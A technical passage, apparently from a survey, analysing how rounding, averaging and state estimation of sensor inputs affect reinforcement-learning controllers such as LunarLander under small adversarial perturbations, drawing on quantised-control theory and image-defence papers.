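If the policy was trained on squeezed inputs, the relevant change is $Q(x+\delta) - Q(x)$. When $\varepsilon$ is below $\Delta$, a perturbation can move each reading across at most one bin edge, so the squeezed reading changes by either zero or $\Delta$. A static perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ crosses an edge with probability $\varepsilon/\Delta$. The mean-square change is therefore $\Delta^2 \cdot \varepsilon/\Delta = \varepsilon\Delta$, and the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{\varepsilon\Delta}$, which is again larger than $\varepsilon$.

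| Budget $\varepsilon$, also the error without a defence | Deployment only: largest error | Deployment only: typical error | In training: typical change | In training: share of static pushes that change a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 8% |
| 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 38% |

At the three smaller budgets, the typical rounding error of 0.038 disturbs the input more than the attack does. This fits the suggestion by Mohan and colleagues that rounding can distort a short observation more than the attack it is meant to stop.

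The columns for squeezing in training need a different interpretation. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the attack leaves a given reading unchanged about 92% of the time and moves it by 0.133 otherwise. A policy might well perform better with a rare jump to a neighbouring level, which it has met in training, than with a small push at every step. It might also perform worse, if one wrong level is enough to fire the wrong engine, and we can't determine which from the mean square.

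Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured this kind of change inside an image classifier. They ran the network on clean and attacked versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images, rounded the first layer's outputs to three bits, and compared the distance between the clean and attacked outputs before and after rounding. Rounding reduced the distance for small attacks but increased it for attacks larger than 3 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

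The enlargement fits the formula, but the shrinking does not, because evenly spread values would show an increase at every budget below $\Delta$. The shrinking probably occurs because the layer's outputs are not evenly spread. The layer sets every negative value to zero and caps values at 6. Three-bit levels on that scale are 0.86 apart, so outputs at or near zero are well below the first rounding boundary, and rounding removes small changes to them.

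### The chance of crossing a boundary

An attacker with several readings to choose from needs only one of them to be near an edge. A single reading lies within $\varepsilon$ of an edge with probability $2\varepsilon/\Delta$, as long as $2\varepsilon$ is at most $\Delta$. If the positions within the bins are independent, all $d$ readings are safe with probability $(1 - 2\varepsilon/\Delta)^d$, and the attacker can change at least one of them with probability

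$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta}\right)^d$$

This is the chance for an adaptive attacker, who can push each reading towards its nearer edge. A static attacker picks the direction without looking at the edges, so $\varepsilon/\Delta$ takes the place of $2\varepsilon/\Delta$. For the running example the two chances are:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
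| 0.005 | 26% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 73% |
| 0.025 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.99% |

These probabilities are per time step, and an episode has hundreds of steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the adaptive attacker can change the rounded vector on about three steps in four.

Widening the bins reduces the adaptive attacker's chance of success only slowly. With eight readings, $\Delta$ must be about $24\varepsilon$ to hold that chance to 50% and about $153\varepsilon$ to hold it to 10%. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second width is 1.53 on a scale of length 2, which leaves two levels per reading, hardly enough to control a landing.

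Crossing a bin edge does not always cause harm, because many neighbouring levels lead to the same action. The independence assumption is also approximate. Position and velocity are clearly related in flight, though their places within their bins are probably much less so. The assumption that readings spread evenly within the bins is more doubtful, because a controller steers some of them toward one particular value.

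### Unequal ranges and the problem of zero

Rounding each LunarLander reading to four bits gives very different step sizes because the declared ranges differ. The last column of this table shows how often an attacker who can shift a reading by up to 0.05, in that reading's own units, can change its rounded value.

| Reading (version 2) | Range | Step $\Delta$ | Largest rounding error | Share an attacker can change |
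|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | ±1.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Horizontal and vertical velocity | ±5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 15% |
| Angle | ±π | 0.42 | 0.21 | 24% |
| Angular velocity | ±5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 15% |
| Leg contacts | 0 to 1 | 0.067 | none on clean values | 100% |

The velocity readings look the best protected only because rounding has removed most of their content. If they stay between −1 and 1 on a normal approach, the policy receives only four different values for each: −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. Two bits are enough to encode four values, so half of each reading's four bits are wasted.

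The leg contacts show the opposite mistake, which is rounding too finely. If an attacker raises a contact from 0 to 0.05, four-bit rounding moves it up to the nearest level, 0.067, whereas one-bit rounding would have restored the 0. A squeezer should therefore use a separate bit depth for each reading, and the designer must know how precise each reading needs to be for the task.

Symmetric ranges bring a further problem. Four bits give an even number of levels, 16, so none falls at zero when the range is centred there. The two nearest levels are $\pm\Delta/2$, and zero lies on the boundary between them. An upright lander therefore reads as tilted by 12 degrees to one side or the other, and an arbitrarily small perturbation decides which. A good controller tries to keep the angle and angular velocity at zero, while image classification has no similar tendency to bring pixels close to mid-grey.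 The crossing formula assumes evenly spread readings, so it is probably too optimistic near the landing pad.

The formula of Nicolae and colleagues rounds down, which introduces an average bias of $-\Delta/2$ and doubles the root-mean-square error from $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$, the value for rounding to nearest, to $\Delta/\sqrt{3}$. For a velocity with a range of ±5, the bias is −0.33, and it doesn't cancel over time as errors of both signs might. A policy can learn to subtract a constant bias only if it trains with the squeezer.

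On the other hand, rounding down moves the bin edges by half a bin, which puts zero in the middle of a bin instead of on an edge. Adding $\Delta/2$ after rounding down keeps this advantage and removes the bias, in effect rounding to the nearest level on a grid that includes zero.

### Why images escape part of the cost

An attacker can almost always push at least one of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture over a rounding edge, so by the crossing formula, rounding should protect images less well than sensor vectors. But each pixel carries very little of the evidence. If $N$ pixels all reflect the same quantity and their rounding errors are independent, the error of their average is $\Delta/\sqrt{12N}$, so averaging 400 pixels reduces the error to a twentieth of that of a single pixel. Averaging doesn't help with eight sensor readings that each measure a different quantity.

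Averaging reduces the harm that rounding does to clean images, but it doesn't remove a coordinated perturbation such as FGSM's. Rounding defeats the attack only if pixel values stay away from the bin edges.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) works out when that happens. It treats rounding as a special case of replacing each pixel with the nearest entry in a list of *codewords*. The list must meet two competing requirements. The codewords must be far apart, so that a small change to a pixel doesn't change which codeword replaces it, and they must represent the data well enough for a classifier to work.

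Evenly spaced levels can merge classes that better-placed levels would keep apart. In the paper's toy example, each picture is a single pixel, with one class near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, while levels at 0.6 and 1 would separate them perfectly.

The proof assumes that the data have true codewords at least $\Gamma$ apart and that every clean pixel lies within $\Gamma/8$ of one. The defender learns codewords from the training pictures by picking the most common pixel value, deleting all values near it and repeating. With enough data, each learned codeword is very probably within a small distance $\eta$ of a true one, where $\eta$ depends on how widely pixels scatter around the codewords. The theorem requires $\eta < \Gamma/16$ and covers attacks that change each pixel by at most $5\eta$.

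An attacked pixel is at most $\Gamma/8 + 5\eta + \eta$ from its own learned codeword, which is less than $\Gamma/2$, and more than $\Gamma/2$ from every other codeword. Every pixel therefore rounds to the right codeword under any attack within the budget. If the true codewords are black (0) and white (1), this allows clean pixels to differ from their true codeword by 0.125 and attacks to change a pixel by almost 0.31.

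The guarantee's one remaining condition is that the network itself must classify correctly when each codeword is off by up to $\eta$, which is a fifth of the size of the attack.

### A certificate, and how MNIST and CIFAR-10 compare

The same reasoning gives a test for an individual picture. If $c^*$ is the codeword nearest to pixel $x_i$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can only move that pixel to a codeword $c$ for which

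$$|x_i - c| \le |x_i - c^*| + 2\varepsilon$$

The defender lists these codewords for every pixel, forms every combination and runs the network on each. If all the outputs are correct, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Chen and colleagues ran this on 10,000 MNIST digits with two codewords. They certified 96.43% of the digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method, which was much more complicated. The share fell to 69.01% at 0.15 and 4.31% at 0.3. Most of that fall was due to limited computing time, because they gave up on any digit with more than about $2^{25}$ to $2^{30}$ combinations. At 0.3, they gave up on 95.67% of the digits and found an actual wrong answer for only 0.02%.

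They also ran adaptive attacks, using BPDA with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. The table gives accuracy in percent for rounding to evenly spaced levels. "Retrained" means the network learned from rounded pictures, the equivalent of squeezing in training. The attack budget was 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 2/255 for ordinary networks and 8/255 for adversarially trained ones, so the rows for these two kinds of network are not comparable.

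| Network | Levels | Clean | Attacked | Clean, retrained | Attacked, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 256 | 99.17 | 0.00 | – | – |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 98.76 | 75.39 | 99.09 | 80.91 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 256 | 98.40 | 92.72 | – | – |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2 | 98.18 | 97.32 | 98.49 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 256 | 95.01 | 4.20 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 16 | 92.71 | 6.72 | 94.22 | 13.84 |
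| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 | 80.38 | 46.44 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 256 | 87.25 | 45.50 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16 | 87.09 | 47.11 | 87.65 | 47.18 |

Rounding MNIST images to black and white gives real protection with almost no downside. He et al. had defeated the same rounding on nearly every digit, but they looked for the smallest change that worked and did not limit its size. On CIFAR-10, four-bit rounding barely helps. Codewords fitted to the data did no better. With 300 colours chosen by frequency, the ordinary network kept 7.6% accuracy under attack, or 20.5% after retraining.

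In the two-level CIFAR-10 row, rounding the input of an already trained network lowered clean accuracy by 57 points, and retraining recovered 42 of them. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the input, and at least part of the rest came from lost information. These proportions may differ for a controller.

The pixel counts explain the contrast between the collections. In a typical MNIST digit, an attacker can move only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other codeword. The CIFAR-10 training pictures contain about four million distinct colours, which are spread continuously and are densest along the greys. With 300 codewords, Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker can reach around $300^{276}$ rounded versions of a typical picture.

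### Do physical readings form clusters?

The proof by Chen and colleagues applies almost unchanged to readings with only two values, such as leg contacts or a gripper that is either open or closed.

Position and angle are different, because a physical object can't get from one value to another without passing through those in between. A controller samples the motion at intervals, so there can be gaps between observed values, but within an episode they can't be wider than the distance covered in one step. If the craft travels a distance of 1 in a hundred steps, it moves about 0.01 per step, so clusters of positions could be at most about 0.01 apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 could move a reading from one cluster to the next. Velocities can change abruptly when a leg hits the ground, but for most of a flight engines and gravity change them gradually.

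A whole sensor vector might still be more structured than its separate readings. A walking robot repeats roughly the same cycle of poses, so its states occupy a small part of the space that the readings could in principle fill. Vector quantisation exploits this by replacing the whole observation with the nearest entry in a learned list. The condition for safety resembles the one for pixels. An attacker who can change each of $d$ readings by $\varepsilon$ can move the vector a distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the clean state lies at distance $\rho$ from its entry and all entries are at least $D$ apart, the attack fails whenever

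$$\rho + \varepsilon\sqrt{d} < \frac{D}{2}$$

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested such lists on simulated robots. One robot, Hopper, has one leg and 11 readings, and they attacked it with a budget of 0.075. Even if a state coincided with its entry, the other entries would need to be about 0.5 away for the guarantee to hold. They settled on lists of 100,000 to 500,000 entries, depending on the task. These are far longer than the two-codeword list for MNIST, which suggests that they finely divide a continuum more than they pick out a few natural clusters. The evidence is weak, though, because they didn't try any list shorter than 50,000 entries.

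The robot's poses form a continuous loop, so wherever the defender divides it, the robot crosses the dividing line on every stride. Near that line, a small perturbation changes the entry that the pose is rounded to.

### A bound on the lost return

The calculations so far concern the policy's input. Luu and colleagues connect the input to the return in their Proposition 1. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ onwards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Let $T_t$ be the transformation of the input in training, $T_d$ the one at deployment, and $\nu^*$ the strongest possible attacker. Then

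$$\max_s \left\{ V^{\pi \circ T_t}(s) - V^{\pi \circ T_d \circ \nu^*}(s) \right\} \le \zeta \, \max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \left\| T_t(s) - T_d(\tilde{s}) \right\|_2$$

The left side is the largest loss of return from any starting state. The right side is a constant $\zeta$ times the largest distance between a transformed clean observation and a transformed attacked one. If a transformation brings the two close together everywhere, the attack can't reduce the return much.

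The proposition assumes that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution whose spread $\sigma$ is the same in every state. It also assumes that when the input moves by some distance, the mean of the distribution moves by at most $K$ times that distance.

The proof starts from a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, in the paper that defined the threat model. The theorem bounds the loss of return by a constant $\kappa$ times the *total variation distance* between the policy's action distributions at the true and the falsified state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of actions, so it runs from 0 to 1. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is at most the distance between their means divided by $2\sigma$, by a standard inequality. Because the policy is smooth, the means differ by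 at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs. For a single action, this gives $\zeta = \kappa K / 2\sigma$.

Luu and colleagues describe $\zeta$ as independent of the policy, but $K$ and $\sigma$ are properties of the policy. This matters in practice because a defender can reduce $K$. Lin and colleagues did something similar in their image classifier by penalising layers that amplify changes. Under an FGSM attack, rounding the layers' outputs to three bits cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 39.3% to 14.1%. With the strongest penalty they tried, accuracy was 49.1% without rounding and 51.3% with it.

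The bound is extremely loose. Zhang and colleagues give

$$\kappa = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, $\kappa$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. But the discounted return always lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, so no attack can cost more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound therefore carries information only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. Take a policy with $K = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and let four-bit rounding move one reading by one level, 0.133. The bound on the loss is then about $13{,}200\,R_{\max}$, some 66 times the largest loss that is possible at all.

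The bound is a poor guide to evenly spaced rounding because it doesn't shrink as the defence improves. The maximum covers all states, including those where every reading is just short of a bin edge. From there the attacker can move all $d$ readings by a full level, a distance of $\Delta\sqrt{d}$. In the running example that is 0.38, whether the budget is 0.05 or a millionth. Without any defence the distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.14 at 0.05. Bins narrower than the budget don't help, because the worst-case shift of a reading is then still at least $\varepsilon$. No bin width makes the right-hand side smaller than it would be without rounding, unless the states avoid the bin edges, which is the cluster condition.

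Luu and colleagues argue more loosely that rounding keeps the distance small overall, which concerns typical states and not the maximum in their proposition. The learning algorithm they used, soft actor-critic, also breaks one of the assumptions because its network sets the spread of the actions separately for each state. The proposition does not apply to the DQN lander, which picks one of four actions and has no Gaussian policy.

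The crossing analysis does not support the bin widths they found by search. On Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the chosen $\Delta$ is exactly $2\varepsilon$. A static push then crosses an edge half the time, and an adaptive attacker can move practically any reading by one level. On the other three tasks, the bins are narrower than the budget. For the inverted pendulum, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and $\Delta$ is 0.05, so a full push moves the rounded reading by six levels, the same 0.3 as without rounding. If squeezing in training improves the return under attack on a task like that, the reason can hardly be that rounding removes small changes.

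## Control theory on coarse and delayed measurements

The calculations so far mostly treat one observation at a time, which suits an image classifier because it handles each picture independently. But a controller's action changes what its sensors measure at the next step, so one false reading can affect the rest of the episode. Later actions may correct the error or make it grow.

The simplest example is a system described by a single number $x$, its distance from a target at zero:

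$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action. With $a = 1.2$ and no action, the distance grows by 20% per step, so 0.01 becomes 0.38 after 20 steps. Control theorists call such a system *unstable*. A pole balanced on its end behaves similarly. A mistake matters less for the lander's position, because a wrong velocity carries the craft off course by the same amount at every step.

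Suppose the controller applies $u = -k(x + e)$, where $e$ is the measurement error and the *gain* $k$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. Then

$$x(t+1) = (a - k)\,x(t) - k\,e$$

Each measurement error shifts the state by $k$ times the error, and every later step multiplies the remaining deviation by $a - k$. If $a = 1.2$, a gain of $k = 1.2$ removes the deviation in one step. With a gain of 0.5, 70% of the deviation remains after each step, so a constant error $e$ builds up to a deviation of $1.67e$. If $a - k$ is above 1 or below −1, the deviation grows without limit, however small the original error.

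In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied networks that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings, without practising in the system. They proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. In tasks with discrete choices, such as picking the next word, errors grow at most polynomially. In one of their simulations, a controller that did nothing eventually stayed closer to the target than any of the learned ones.

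Reinforcement learning trains the policy in the loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But adding squeezing only at deployment puts the policy in a loop it never trained in.

### Rounding inside a loop

Take $a = 1.2$ and a gain of 1.2. The next state is then $-1.2$ times the measurement error, so an attack of size $\varepsilon$ leaves the state within $1.2\varepsilon$ of the target. With rounding, the measurement can be off by $\varepsilon + \Delta/2$, and the bound becomes

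$$|x| \le 1.2\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\Delta}{2}\right)$$

Four-bit rounding gives the lander's horizontal position a bin width of 0.2. For an attack of 0.01, this rounding raises the bound from 0.012 to 0.132.

Most of that deviation can occur without an attacker. Suppose the levels include zero and the state starts at 0.01. The controller reads zero and does nothing, while the state grows by 20% per step. After 13 steps it reaches 0.107, which rounds to 0.2. The controller overcorrects and sends the state to −0.112, which rounds to −0.2, and the next action sends it back to 0.106. From then on the state stays between 0.096 and 0.12 from the target, usually switching sides at each step.

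Retraining can't reduce the worst-case distance from the target below 0.12 for a policy without memory. Such a policy takes the same action for every state in a bin, and the system stretches a bin of width 0.2 into an interval of width 0.24. Whatever the action, one end of that interval is at least 0.12 from the target.

The lander has a similar problem. The simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, has a simple hand-written controller that aims for a tilt, in radians, of half the horizontal position plus the horizontal velocity. It caps the result at 0.4, and according to a comment in the code, anything larger is bad. If the craft hovers exactly above the pad without drifting, the target tilt should be zero. Four-bit rounding over the version 2 ranges has no level at zero, so the controller reads a position of ±0.1 and a velocity of ±0.33. It then aims for 0.38 radians (22 degrees) when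 the two signs agree and 16 degrees when they differ.

### What fixed levels can and cannot achieve

Long before neural controllers, Kalman pointed out in a 1956 paper that rounding to a finite set of levels makes a stabilising controller oscillate or behave chaotically. Fu and Xie (2005) trace the observation to that paper in *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control*.

In *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, Delchamps (1990) showed that no control strategy can bring every trajectory of an unstable linear system to zero if the state measurements are quantised. The result applies to systems that don't change over time and quantisers with fixed levels.

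In the worked loop, when zero lies inside a bin, two states in that bin produce the same reading and therefore the same action. The gap between them grows by 20% per step, so they can't both settle at zero. Delchamps found that if the system is only mildly unstable, a suitable strategy can still hold the state very close to zero for a long time.

Delchamps also found that treating rounding errors as random noise predicts the wrong long-run behaviour. For a bin width of 0.2, the noise formula gives a typical rounding error of 0.058, which would put the state about 0.07 from the target. In the worked example, the state stays at least 0.096 away because the loop keeps pushing it back to the bin edges, where rounding errors are largest.

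A delay in the feedback does not remove these oscillations. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017) simulated an unstable system with delayed, quantised feedback and found oscillations whose size depended on the quantisation step. When the step was fine enough, the oscillations were negligible in practice.

Fixed levels work better if they are closer together near the target. Elia and Mitter (2001), in *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information*, proved that the coarsest quantiser that stabilises a linear system with one input has logarithmic levels, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Their definition of stability requires a quadratic measure of the distance from the target to shrink at every step.

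In the worked loop, the state shrinks whenever the rounding error is smaller than $x/1.2$, or 83% of the distance from the target. Each level can therefore be almost eleven times the one below it, for example at about 0.001, 0.011 and 0.12. Evenly spaced levels fail this condition near zero, where even a small rounding error is larger than $x$.

The proof requires infinitely many levels, spaced more closely toward zero. Elia and Mitter obtain only *practical stability* with a finite number. Fu and Xie explain that a state starting within some region then converges to a small oscillation.

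Logarithmic levels are a poor defence, however. Suppose each level is twice the one before, and the quantiser rounds to the nearest. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can keep the state up to about $2.7\varepsilon$ from the target. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is about 0.027, much better than the 0.132 for evenly spaced levels but worse than the 0.012 without rounding. The levels that suit the controller are finest near the target, so an attacker can easily move readings across several of them there. Absorbing the attack would require wide bins in that region.

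### The data-rate theorem

How much information does a controller need at all? Between 1999 and 2004, several groups proved versions of the *data-rate theorem*. For a linear system, the number of bits per step must exceed

$$R_{\min} = \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the system's eigenvalues, or growth factors, and the sum covers only those with magnitude at least 1. With a single factor $a$, the range of possible states stretches by $a$ at every step. $R$ bits can divide that range into $2^R$ parts, so the uncertainty shrinks only if $2^R$ is larger than $a$.

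For $a = 1.2$ the minimum is 0.26 bits per step. A metre-long pole with its weight at the top, controlled 50 times a second, has a growth factor of about 1.065 and needs about 0.09 bits per step, or one bit every eleven steps. Eight four-bit readings provide 32 bits per step, so the theorem can't explain why four-bit rounding would make a controller fail.

What the theorem takes for granted is a controller with a memory and an exact model of the system. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe a scheme that needs only the sign of $x$ when $a$ is below 2. The controller knows that the state lies within some distance $C$ of zero. The sign tells it which half of that range the state is in, and it chooses the action that moves the middle of that half to zero. If outside disturbances never exceed $B$, the new bound is

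$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{a}{2}\,C + B$$

For $a = 1.2$, the bound approaches $2.5B$. Without disturbances, the bound shrinks to zero. This doesn't contradict Delchamps's result as long as zero is on the edge between two bins, because the sign then always carries information.

An attacker can flip the sign only when the state is within $\varepsilon$ of zero. Substituting the resulting error, $1.2\varepsilon$, for $B$ in the formula gives a final bound of $3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a policy with memory that reads one bit keeps the state within 0.03 of zero, while a policy without memory can leave it 0.132 away with four-bit rounding. Most of the damage in the worked loop therefore comes from the policy's lack of memory, although the unrounded reading still does better than either.

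The sign scheme fails if a large disturbance pushes the state outside the range the controller assumes. To handle this, Kostina and colleagues' quantiser checks the range from time to time and widens it when necessary. They adapted the idea from *Quantized feedback stabilization of linear systems* (Brockett and Liberzon, 2000), in which the quantiser "zooms out" until its range includes the state, then "zooms in" as the controller drives the state towards zero. The squeezers in the benchmarks have fixed levels, so they do not zoom in or out.

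Fu and Xie warn that many results for adjustable quantisers may be impractical because most concern only stability, the controller often behaves badly before it settles, and the theory usually assumes that the bits arrive without errors. Even error-free transmission does not protect against an attacker who falsifies the reading before it is quantised. *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty* (2026) goes beyond stability to analyse how the data rate limits worst-case performance, which is more useful for a defender to know than whether the state remains bounded.

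### What averaging over time removes

Averaging three successive readings cuts the variance of independent random noise to a third, so the typical error falls by 42%. It doesn't reduce a constant falsification. If the attacker adds 0.05 to each of the three readings, the average is also 0.05 too high. Pushes in alternating directions partly cancel, so a window of three leaves a third of their size. Gradient attacks don't have to alternate, because the gradient will often keep the same sign for several steps while the craft moves smoothly. Even a static attack can therefore avoid the cancellation.

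The median is better than the mean against isolated spikes. For the successive readings 0.20, 0.20, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20, the five-step median stays at 0.20, while a three-step mean jumps to 0.45 and stays there for three steps. A five-step median can discard two false readings per window, which is enough if the attacker alters every third reading. If the attacker alters every second reading in the same direction, half of the windows contain three false readings, and the median of each of those windows is false.

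Against Gaussian noise, the five-step median leaves about 29% of the variance, slightly less than the three-step mean but more than the 20% left by a five-step mean. Neither the five-step median nor the three-step mean uses future readings, because a controller can't wait for them. The online textbook DSP Guide notes that a one-sided average shifts its output relative to the input, which is why the three-step mean lags by one step. The five-step median lags by two steps for the same reason.

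### How delay destabilises a loop

Now put the three-step mean in front of the controller with a gain equal to $a$:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) - a\,\frac{x(t) + x(t-1) + x(t-2)}{3}$$

To find out whether deviations die away, look for solutions in which $x$ changes by a constant factor $z$ at every step. Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives

$$z^3 - \frac{2a}{3}z^2 + \frac{a}{3}z + \frac{a}{3} = 0$$

The loop is stable if every solution has a magnitude below 1. For $a = 1.2$, the largest magnitude is about 0.96. The state oscillates with a period of roughly seven steps, and the oscillations take 19 steps to halve in size. For $a = 1.5$, the largest magnitude is about 1.07, so the oscillations double in size every 11 steps. The loop becomes unstable at $a = (\sqrt{13}-1)/2$, or about 1.30. Without the mean, the same controller brings the state to zero in one step for both values of $a$.

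A policy trained with the filter can learn to react more gently. The next table compares gains of 1.2 and 0.4 for $a = 1.2$. "Noise" is the typical deviation of the state when independent random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs every reading. "Attack" is the largest deviation an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can cause by choosing the direction of each push.

| Controller | Largest root | Noise | Attack |
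|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1.2, no filter | 0 | $1.2\sigma$ | $1.2\varepsilon$ |
| Gain 1.2, three-step mean | 0.96 | $2.4\sigma$ | about $16\varepsilon$ |
| Gain 0.4, no filter | 0.80 | $0.67\sigma$ | $2.0\varepsilon$ |
| Gain 0.4, three-step mean | 0.70 | $0.77\sigma$ | $2.1\varepsilon$ |

Adding the mean to the unchanged controller reduces the noise in the reading but doubles the effect of random noise on the state. It increases the attacker's effect far more, because falsifications timed to the loop's seven-step oscillation build up. Lowering the gain removes nearly all of this harm, but the mean still brings little benefit because a low gain already spreads the controller's response over several readings. For $a = 1.5$, a gain of 0.7 would make the loop with the mean stable again, but a constant falsification $e$ would then shift the state by $3.5e$ instead of $1.5e$.

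Delay matters less if the system is stable on its own. In the simulated stable system of Simchowitz and colleagues, controllers that took four or eight actions per reading drifted less than those that read the sensors before every action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also explains compounding errors by the system's stability, meaning how sensitive it is to small changes in its state or actions.

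### Comparing delay with coarse levels

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, give an exact formula that covers both delay and rounding. Disturbances of size at most 1 strike the one-number system, and $T$ is the number of steps between the moment a disturbance affects the state and the moment an action can counter it. With $R$ bits per step, the best possible controller can keep the state within

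$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} |a|^{i-1} + \frac{|a|^T}{2^R - |a|}$$

of the target, provided that $T$ is at least 1 and $2^R$ is larger than $|a|$. The sum is the cost of delay, and the fraction is the extra cost of rounding. Ordinary feedback has $T = 1$, because the controller sees a disturbance only after it has changed the state. For $a = 1.2$ the formula gives these values:

| Bits per step | Ordinary feedback | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
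|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.21 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 2.30 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.71 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 5.80 |

In the formula, one step of delay adds about 1.2, while going from eight bits to four adds less than 0.1. This comparison understates the harm from rounding, because the formula assumes that the action is rounded, that the quantiser's levels exactly suit the task, and that the controller knows the full history of states and disturbances. A four-bit squeezer that spreads its levels over a declared sensor range wastes many of them, as it does for the lander's velocities.

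### How long one step lasts

The effect of a one-step delay depends on the control rate. The LunarLander source file sets 50 frames per second and advances the physics by one frame per action, so each step lasts 0.02 seconds. The three-step mean therefore delays a steadily changing reading by 0.02 seconds, and the five-step median delays it by 0.04 seconds. Even at a horizontal velocity reading of 1, the horizontal position reading changes by 0.01 per step, which is a tenth of the largest error from four-bit rounding.

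In highway-env, a simulator of motorway driving, the same filters cause much longer delays. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator, documents a default of one decision and 15 simulation frames per second, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that one action typically spans 15 frames. The mean therefore adds a delay of one second and the median two. With the mean, a car closing in on a slower one at 5 metres per second would read the gap as 5 metres longer than it is, and with the median, 10 metres longer. The default reward favours speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, so a car at those speeds covers 20 to 30 metres during one step.

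A filter described only by its number of steps can thus be harmless in one simulator and dangerous in another.

### Estimating the state with a model

A *state estimator* combines past readings with a model of how the system moves. The best-known example is the Kalman filter. At every step it predicts the new state from its last estimate $\hat{x}$ and the controller's own action, and then corrects the prediction using the new reading $y$:

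$$\hat{x}(t) = \hat{x}^-(t) + L\left(y(t) - \hat{x}^-(t)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^-(t) = a\,\hat{x}(t-1) + u(t-1)$$

In this one-number case, the weight $L$ is between 0 and 1, large when the readings are reliable compared with the prediction and small when they are noisy. The estimator moves its old estimate forward to the present before combining it with the new reading, whereas an average mixes in old positions as if nothing had moved.

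If the controller receives every reading one step late, it can compute the current state by multiplying the old reading by 1.2 and adding its last action. Without errors the result is exact, and the loop again reaches zero in one step. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ leaves the state within $1.44\varepsilon$ of zero, compared with about $16\varepsilon$ for the three-step mean at the same gain. However, the estimator needs a correct model and a record of the action the controller took.

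When random noise is the only disturbance, the best weight in the worked loop is $L = 1 - 1/a^2$, or 0.31 for $a = 1.2$. Each step then multiplies deviations by 0.83. For $a = 1.5$, where the mean made the loop unstable, each step multiplies them by 0.67.

The filter is optimal only when the errors are random, independent and zero on average. With $a = 1.2$, it reduces the typical deviation due to noise from $1.2\sigma$ to $0.66\sigma$, but raises the largest deviation due to an attack from $1.2\varepsilon$ to $2.2\varepsilon$. It gives more weight to its prediction than to the readings, so its estimate is slow to reflect the real deviation that a constant falsification causes.

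An estimator that receives a sensor vector can check the readings against each other, which is impossible in this one-number example. In LunarLander, the horizontal position should change at each step by about a hundredth of the horizontal velocity reading. At a velocity reading of 0.5, the expected change is about 0.005, so a falsified jump of 0.05 is ten times the expected change. The estimator can give such a reading less weight or reject it. An attacker who knows this can shift the position gradually and falsify the velocity to match.

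Designers of linear systems with random noise can build the estimator and the controller separately and still get the best combination. That guarantee doesn't generally hold for nonlinear systems, such as a lander with a neural policy. The lander's motion also changes abruptly when a leg touches the ground, and a model of free flight is then no longer accurate.

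## Benchmarks that add squeezing to a finished controller

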